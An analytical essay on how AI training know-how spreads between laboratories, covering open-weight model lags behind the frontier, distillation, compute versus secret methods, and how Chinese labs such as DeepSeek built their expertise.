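A year's delay matters more in AI than in most industries because the knowledge goes out of date quickly. If know-how stays current for about two and a half years, as the earlier estimate assumed, a year of paid leave uses up 40% of that time. The researcher also misses a year of experiments. Non-competes therefore make departing researchers less useful to rivals, but they don't stop people from leaving, and DeepMind has still lost many.

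Companies in California have to rely mainly on pay, shares and interesting work to keep people, and these don't always succeed. Dawn.fi noted with some surprise that Cat Wu left Anthropic shortly before its expected stock-market listing, when employees could expect to sell many of their shares.

### Conversation

When Jordan Schneider asked how unpublished knowledge got out, Wang answered, "honestly, just San Francisco parties." Former classmates and colleagues met and talked, and others talked after leaving their jobs. George Hotz, a guest on Wang's podcast, had revealed supposed details of GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design. Wang also accused Upstage AI of taking an idea that had been "in the air" and publishing it under a new name. He thought any valuable idea would leak from such a small community.

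Engineers in much older industries behave similarly. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American companies that made steel from scrap. Managers at ten of them said their companies routinely exchanged proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would ring someone he had met at a conference. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The managers gave very similar accounts, though von Hippel couldn't check their accuracy.

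The engineers gave help expecting some in return, and they kept what seemed vital to themselves. This suggests that conversation mostly helps people who already have something to offer. A researcher at one leading laboratory might get a useful hint from a friend at another, while a newcomer with nothing to trade would hear much less. The engineers' secrecy also limits Wang's claim, since people may talk freely about everything except the few details that matter most.

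But engineers may misjudge which know-how is vital. One steel company earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at an industry meeting. Someone at an AI laboratory could make the same mistake, particularly if they know only their own part of the recipe and can't tell what a rival lacks.

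Know-how trading varies by industry. Von Hippel's students found it common among aerospace companies but rare or absent among producers of a particular enzyme. The one steel company that refused to trade said secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steel, which it considered its real rivals. We don't know which of these industries the AI laboratories resemble most. Wang's account suggests a fair amount of trading, but he spoke before Llama 3's release in 2024, and the laboratories have since become more guarded about what they publish.

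In conversation, people can pass on an idea, a warning that something doesn't work, or news of what a rival is trying, which can save months of experiments. They can't easily pass on the thousands of lines of code and many small decisions that make up a recipe, and they can't monitor another lab's training runs.

### Partial knowledge that goes out of date

Even someone who moves permanently takes only part of the know-how. Fanelli said that it was spread across experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, and that some people at OpenAI might have unique ideas but lack the other skills needed to use them. What a departing employee can contribute also depends on their previous work. Fanelli contrasted Mistral, whose founders soon built better models than LLaMA at the same size, with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI but had not matched GPT-4 when he spoke. Anthropic has since become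 one of the leading laboratories, so it managed to learn or hire whatever it was missing.

Knowledge loses value even if nobody else learns it. Wang said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and Fanelli argued that anyone who obtained the model about two years later would be two years behind by the time they got it running. Similarly, someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and remembers GPT-4's settings perfectly could help a company trying to reach GPT-4's level, but her knowledge would be a poor guide to current models, which depend much more on reinforcement learning.

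A researcher's judgement probably stays useful longer than her knowledge of specific training settings. If she has learned to tell a harmless loss spike from a dangerous one, she can still use that skill when the architecture changes, although some of her instincts will be wrong. But her knowledge will become dated unless her new employer gives her chips and current projects.

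## How fast do other developers catch up, and does that show the know-how has spread?

A capability that one developer reaches usually appears elsewhere soon, but this alone does not show that know-how has spread. The best open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after roughly four to eight months. Some researchers take this as a sign that the leaders have few secrets, and developers would be expected to catch up quickly if papers, job moves and gossip carried enough know-how between laboratories. But a developer can also catch up by training on a rival's outputs, preparing its models for the tests, stealing files or buying more chips, even if its staff do not know what the rival's staff know.

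### The measured lags

Using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by three months on average. It repeated the analysis for the first five months of 2026 and found a lag of four months.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and the test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

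Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so by the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. A developer that rarely releases models will therefore look slower than one that releases them often, even if both know the same things.

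The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI adds that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two open-weight models and looks only at cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI also tested both in a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would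 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its time.

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. But it warned that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag. On an Epoch AI index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture being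 assembled.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a longer lag than any of these. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek had estimated only three to six months. At the low end, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted trends to data on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

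| Measured by | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models on a general index since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
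| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

One release can make the lag seem to disappear for a few weeks. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the model that was Anthropic's flagship until June in a general ranking of text models. Kimi K3 also ranked third on another company's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models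 behind American ones, while people kept saying that China was catching up.

Because these lags also describe only the best follower, a four-month lag means that at least one team can match the leaders after four months. Such a team may need only a few experienced people, as the start-ups showed, so the lag could be short even if fewer than 200 people can direct a frontier run. The lag of the tenth-best follower would be better evidence of how widely the know-how has spread, but none of these studies measures it.

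### Reasoning models and AlphaFold 2

Benchmark scores reflect many techniques at once, so it also helps to follow a single technique across laboratories. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months later. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several laboratories followed OpenAI within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

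Some laboratories may have learned how to build reasoning models much faster than their release dates suggest. Anson Ho of Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet until February 2025, about five months after o1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic already had nearly everything it needed, and it spent most of those five months training, testing and preparing a product.

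But OpenAI had the method long before anyone else saw it. An early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, 14 months before R1. A lag between two release dates leaves out the time when the leader kept a capability secret, so it can understate how long the secret lasted.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is an example from outside language models. A small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months of AlphaFold 2's first appearance. DeepMind had by then disclosed only an outline. The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, used attention, and had a structure component that handled rotations of the protein consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, training objectives or training tricks, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day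 the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

RoseTTAFold only partly reproduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy. By Ho's reading of a chart, it scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold probably used about half the compute, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an outline of the method and the news that it worked got a small team most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The remaining ten points roughly reflect the combined effect of DeepMind's unpublished details and extra compute.

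### What insiders know early

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, compared a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that would tell him everything he was going to know some months later. His median guess was that the crystal ball would have to see two and a half months ahead to be as useful as the job. He said this was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

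This estimate comes from one person's guess and an informal poll. Shlegeris was also valuing information for his job of making AI go well, not for building models. He hears more than most outsiders because he often talks to laboratory staff, so someone without those contacts would need a crystal ball that saw further into the future. On the other hand, employees learn mainly about one company, and not everything about it. He thought a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

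His article is most useful for its list of secrets that did hold for a while. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 quiet for about ten months. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about how it trained models to reason, though Shlegeris had heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

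Shlegeris ranked new algorithms last among the things insiders know, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. But this assumes that catching up quickly shows the know-how has spread, so his figure of 2.5 months can't independently support that inference. He acknowledged the difficulty in a note. Developers of open-weight models have probably distilled a good deal from other models, so their algorithms may be further behind than their scores are.

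In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) interviewed Denain, the head of Epoch AI's insights team, partly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Denain doubted that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific that should alarm them far more than the public evidence does. But he said he lacked full information, and that internal teams might be watching measures nobody else has, such as how much compute a new pretraining method saves.

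### How much does compute explain?

Followers might also stay close because know-how matters less than compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured each model by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. They took most of the models from a public leaderboard for open-weight models and added closed models from other sources.

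They calculated each model's training compute as *c* = 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. They then fitted this equation, in which *y* is the corrected score:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The term *δ* depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures methods that everyone adopted. The term *ν* depends only on the developer and is the "secret sauce". The remainder, *ε*, is specific to each model.

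The estimate of *β* was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by *β* gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The *δ* for the last period was 0.69, so matching a score from that period would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) in the first.

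Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and among ten major developers it explained 45%. Developer effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. Differences between individual models accounted for the remaining third to half of the variation.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. About 5,000 times more compute added 2.9, shared methods added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's secret sauce added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, mainly because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the researchers summarise as 80 to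 90%.

That range depends on two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. The researchers repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute was again the largest contributor, at +1.5, compared with +0.7 for shared methods. The table for this check lists four contributions that add up to 1.2 but gives their total as 2.5, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

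Technique mattered much more for smaller models. Over the period, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared and secret methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Nvidia and Microsoft did as well with a given amount of compute as small developers would with about 60 times more, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold.

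These figures show little about the leading closed laboratories. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were positive, but the standard errors were nearly as large as the estimates, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or a very large one.

Efficiency varied widely even within one company. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 186. Some of this variation must come from specialisation, since a model tuned for one kind of task may do badly on a general test, and some may come from companies improving over time. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company has a secret formula that it applies to everything it trains. It fits better with the records of Marin and the K2 Team, whose methods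 worked on one model and then caused problems on another.

The regression still can't show that know-how hardly matters at the frontier. Training a much larger model takes skill, and Meta's disappointment with Llama 4 suggests that chips alone don't supply it. In the regression, that skill looks like an effect of compute, because only teams that have it release very large models and failed runs don't appear in the data. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Reasoning was among the most valuable secrets of the period, so leaving those models out probably makes know-how look less important than it was.

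### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models, also called Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho examines whether companies that far behind can make up the difference by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or distilling the leaders' models. He considers whether each route helps followers more than leaders, because an improvement that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

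He doubted that followers can out-invent the leaders. Scarcity pushes followers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced original methods. A company with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and the leaders have more of it. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. The biggest advances, including the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning, came from OpenAI and Google.

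Other developers have replicated o1 and AlphaFold 2, but replication takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, a training run might take three months, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Ho also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

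This last point is probably his best evidence on whether the know-how has spread. A company with a complete, working recipe could skip most of the experiments before the final run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI evidently can't, or at least don't. Some of their experiments may be attempts at something new, and some probably adjust known methods to their own data and chips, which the K2 Team had to do even with its own methods. So their spending on experiments suggests that followers lack ready-made recipes, but it doesn't show how much of the underlying know-how they lack.

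Distillation looked the most promising to Ho. Strictly, it means training a model on a larger model's full set of probabilities for each next token. Outsiders normally see only finished answers, so they usually train on those instead, and people call that distillation too. Training on answers needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of holding at least 10 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, or 100 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000. It made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, The Korea Times reported.

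Ho estimated how much compute distillation saved when DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found savings of several-fold on a set of science questions and more than a hundredfold on mathematics. He suspected that the difference reflected the benchmarks more than general ability, and tentatively guessed that the overall savings were several-fold. Distillation also works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a school mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

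A follower that distils still needs some know-how of its own. Making a model reason well across many kinds of task usually requires running reinforcement learning at scale and building the environments for it. Z.ai seems able to do this. It announced that GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The improvement took about two months. Outsiders don't know whether any of the training material came from rivals' models.

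Ho concluded that followers probably can't fully make up for having only a tenth of the compute, though distillation might shrink the gap severalfold. He also guessed, again with little confidence, that the lag had stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute had too. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening.

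### Tuning to the tests, and theft

Developers can also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, by training on similar questions or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. The lag on public tests would then be shorter than the lag in general ability. The two estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI's estimate of four months relies heavily on public benchmarks, while CAISI's estimate of eight months uses nine benchmarks, including two that developers couldn't have trained on. One is a restricted set of abstract puzzles, and the other is a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself.

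The comparison is rough because CAISI assessed one model with its own method, while Epoch AI averaged over five months and used a lenient test. Using Epoch AI's stricter test halves the difference. AISI's results are also evidence against tuning as the cause of most of the short lag, because AISI used its own cyber tasks and still found lags of four to seven months.

Theft would be harder to see in these measurements. If a follower stole a leader's weights or training code, its models could catch up before its staff had learned much. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that Chinese espionage could close the gap this way, but the lags alone can't show whether he is right. A follower that relied on theft would have to steal again for each generation of models or learn enough from the stolen files to continue alone. In the second case the know-how would have spread, but only to one more company.

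### How long a lag should a compute gap cause?

Mertens and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether the measured lags are short or long for developers with so little compute. A follower with exactly the leader's know-how and a tenth of its training compute should be able to match what the leader could do when the leader's effective compute was a tenth of today's. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods.

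Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between two periods whose midpoints lie about 19 months apart, or about 3.5-fold a year. Actual compute rose nearly fourfold a year, based on Epoch AI's estimates of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, though the Grok 4 figure is much less certain. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of 13- or 14-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the compute should be about ten and a half months behind. If the end point is instead GPT-5, which took far less compute than Grok 4, the growth is slower and the lag is about 16 months.

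The measured lags are shorter than either figure, and distillation could explain the difference. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, the lag predicted from the Grok 4 figure would fall to about five and a half months, in the middle of the measurements. This calculation ignores the compute that developers spend on post-training and on answering questions, and a factor of three is only one possible reading of "several-fold".

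We also can't use the arithmetic to distinguish a follower that knows as much as the leaders from one that knows less and distils more. Some followers might even use better methods than the leaders, since having less compute gives them more reason to save it. But a lag of four to eight months is about what we would expect from teams with the same know-how, a tenth of the compute and some distillation, so the lag alone is no reason to think they are missing important secrets.

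### Observations that would separate the explanations

Distillation should help most where a rival's public model answers freely, and least where the rival blocks requests or hides the model's reasoning. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws and suggested distillation as a possible reason. The evidence is thin, because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Z.ai called GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests they came from general training in coding and not from copying a rival's exploits. Distillation becomes a better explanation if several followers lag much further in the areas where leaders restrict their models than in other areas.

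Cutting followers off from the leading models would be a more direct test, and something like it began in late 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with them. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asia, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips. If Chinese models fall further behind, either change could be the cause.

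Comparing companies would help separate the effects of chip restrictions from those of defences against distillation. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so tighter rules on Nvidia's should hurt it less than they hurt Zhipu AI, though the move may cause other problems. Open-weight developers in the United States and Europe keep their access to chips but face the same defences as everyone else. If they fall behind as well, much of the catching up depended on distillation.

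To account for tuning to public tests, researchers can measure the lag on both public and unseen tests, using the same models and the same statistical rule. If a follower suddenly reproduced a method that a leader had neither published nor released in a product, theft would be the most likely explanation, because the follower would have had nothing to distil and no public test to prepare for. A departing employee could also have brought the method to the follower, so investigators would need to check who had changed jobs.

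Know-how would show up most clearly in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. If two laboratories trained base models with equal compute on text from before chatbot output filled the web, any large difference in quality would come mostly from the choice of data, the architecture and the handling of the run. Another sign is the share of compute that follower companies use for experiments. If it falls while their lag stays the same, they are probably getting recipes that already work. If it stays high, they are still finding out for themselves much of what the leaders know.

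## How did Chinese laboratories acquire the know-how?

By 2026, several Chinese companies were training models that trailed the best by only months. There is little sign that DeepSeek, the best documented of them, hired from the leading American laboratories. Its staff seem to have learned mainly from published work and from training one model after another. Its case suggests that a developer could get close to the frontier without hiring people from those laboratories. We know less about the other companies, and distillation and theft may have helped any of them, including DeepSeek.

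### DeepSeek's first year of models

DeepSeek started in 2023. Its first paper, in January 2024, described a model with 67 billion parameters and a training set of 2 trillion tokens. Its engineers noted that published scaling laws disagreed with one another, so they ran their own experiments. The model beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on several tests. In May the company released a 236-billion-parameter model, trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, with a new form of attention that needs less memory. It released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, in December, and the reasoning model R1 a month later.

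The company credited 105 people with research and engineering on the May model and 148 on DeepSeek-V3. The 31 veterans who worked on everything had already built three models together by the time V3 came out. In about a year, they had gained much of the experience Luan wanted, without anyone bringing it from OpenAI or Google. The learning was probably expensive. DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million covered only V3's final run, and outside experts have put the total compute bill closer to half a billion dollars.

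### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a database that builds career histories from the affiliations on people's publications. They repeated the analysis in 2026 with two more papers.

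| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Veterans only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 with known affiliations | 10 of 31 |

More than half the authors had apparently never studied or worked outside China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 with American experience had spent only one year in the United States. American experience was hardly more common among the veterans (8 of 28) than in the whole group, so a small returning elite doesn't seem to have taught everyone else.

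The 49 people had links with 65 American institutions, mostly universities, and no institution had more than three of them. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI don't appear. OpenAlex would have no record of someone's time at OpenAI if they published nothing there, so a few such people could be missing. But a year at Auburn University, which two of the 49 had links with, would not have taught anyone how to run a frontier training project.

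The database contains errors, and some entries look wrong. The study lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It shows Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, moving through the British arm of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies, and then to Australia. The number of veterans recorded as having only ever been at Chinese institutions fell from 14 to 10 in a year. That drop is more likely due to database errors than to several of DeepSeek's busiest engineers taking posts abroad.

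*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) helps to show the direction of the errors. It compared OpenAlex with records that AI tools had checked for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. In information and electronics, the field closest to AI, OpenAlex included more than 90% of a scholar's papers, but its profiles often also included papers by other people with the same name. One profile, for Zhiguo Zhang, listed three unrelated sets of institutions, so it probably combined three people.

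The true share of home-grown authors is probably higher than 55%, because mixing up names tends to attribute somebody else's foreign career to people who never left China. The authors with no known affiliation are another reason to expect a higher share, since in 2025 they had published very little and were probably young. If all 85 of them in the 2026 update had only ever been at Chinese institutions, the share would be about 65%.

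Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States is failing to keep the researchers it trains, since 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Their data can't show this, because they sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Chinese researchers who moved to America and stayed there had almost no chance of being included. Epoch AI's Anson Ho says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, which is compatible with the 70% figure.

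DeepSeek does not represent every Chinese developer. ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, in charge of basic AI research in 2025, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. One such hire could save a company many months of work. There is much less evidence about most staff at Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance than about DeepSeek's, and it comes mainly from visitors, headcounts and job adverts.

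### Students on the main training runs

In spring 2026 a group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine or ten days visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories. Nathan Lambert, a member of the group who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large proportion of the core contributors at all the laboratories were still students.

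Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by another member of the group, reports that many of the "interns" the visitors met were doctoral students who stayed for one or two years. They had the same access to data, chips and systems as full-time employees and ran their own experiments. Their average age was in the mid-20s, and most had never studied abroad.

The laboratories hired newcomers partly because they thought language models were too new, and changing too quickly, for long experience in older kinds of AI to be much help. Universities can't give students enough chips to test their ideas, so professors are happy to send students to a company that can, especially if they can still publish. Researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University have written papers together this way. Lambert adds that newcomers have fewer fixed opinions about what should work, and are more willing to do dull jobs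 that improve the final model.

If this is right, the laboratories are training people as well as employing them. DeepSeek released V4 and V4.1-Flash five months apart, so a student who stayed for a year could work on two models through to release. Researchers told Lambert that people often move between Chinese companies, much as they do in America, and a graduating student can take that experience to any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, according to Lambert, and interns at Google may be kept away from the important work.

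A student with access to a full training run may have spent the year on one part of the data pipeline rather than directing the run. The travellers' accounts come from the same trip, so they don't confirm each other as well as accounts of separate visits would. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a third traveller, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. A self-described employee of one of the laboratories, commenting on Lambert's article, thought that the rivalry between them was real and that people had hidden it from a visitor.

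The accounts also don't fit well with the Hoover figures. Zegart and Johnston argued that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all", because the median author had 24 publications and the average author 61. Few people in their mid-20s have written 24 papers. DeepSeek's staff may be older than the people the travellers met, and the database probably also lists other people's papers under some of their names.

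### Does China have a hundred times more people?

In July 2026 Guohao Li, founder of the open-source AI project CAMEL-AI, claimed that China has a hundred times more people who can train language models, presumably compared with the United States. He based this on personal observation rather than a count.

The claim can't be right if it refers to people who could train a good model from public methods. The earlier central estimate puts about 1,500 such people at the five leading American laboratories alone. A hundred times that would be 150,000, more than five times the high estimate for the whole world and nearly nine times the number of people in that estimate who had recently earned a doctorate in AI or computer science.

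The companies are also too small. The AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) puts staff at about 300 for Moonshot, more than 400 for MiniMax and more than 1,000 for Zhipu. Their combined total, which includes sales and administrative staff, is well under half of OpenAI's workforce in March 2026.

These headcounts suggest that the earlier estimate of 240 component specialists at each Chinese firm was too high for the smallest ones, since 240 would be 80% of Moonshot's staff. Halving the figure for Moonshot and MiniMax would lower the central estimate of component specialists worldwide by about 5%. If the headcounts leave out interns, including them could offset some of this reduction.

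Li may have been right about something narrower. In China, companies with no obvious need for a language model build their own. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained one with 560 billion parameters, and Xiaomi and Ant Group have laboratories too. Lambert says that similar American companies would buy the service. In a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), he wrote that some Chinese laboratories started building models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models within about six months.

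So outside the leading laboratories, China may well have several times more people who have worked on a complete training run. That would be far less than a hundredfold advantage, and it is weak evidence of who could run a frontier project.

### What the job adverts ask for

Companies that keep their methods private still have to tell applicants what skills they need. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Denain discussed the findings with Lambert in their September interview.

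The clearest difference from American laboratories was that technical jobs at the Chinese companies required only 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 years at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese figure depends heavily on adverts that state no minimum or are aimed at students. Among Chinese adverts that gave a number, the average was 3.4 years. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering jobs were advertised through campus recruitment, partly because the government presses universities to find work for their graduates.

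These are minimum requirements, and companies may find their most important people through personal contacts rather than adverts. Still, an employer that recruits beginners has to teach them, so the low requirements suggest that all six companies have enough experienced staff to do this. That fits the travellers' accounts of students working on the main models.

The adverts also suggest what a company doesn't yet know how to do. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 new openings in March, including one for an engineer to build infrastructure for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). On 15 June DeepSeek said it would at least double the size of every department, according to The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Most of the vacancies were for engineers to build software for agents. MiniMax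 and Alibaba had already made agents, but DeepSeek hadn't released one. Being very good at pretraining evidently hadn't given DeepSeek everything it needed to do so.

Chinese laboratories need engineers who can work with Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's, a need that American companies mostly don't have. ByteDance advertised for engineers who could speed up its models using Nvidia's software, and separately for people who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Zhipu told applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the size of the company's largest. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Their engineers therefore have to learn two sets of tools, and only some of their knowledge carries over from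 one to the other.

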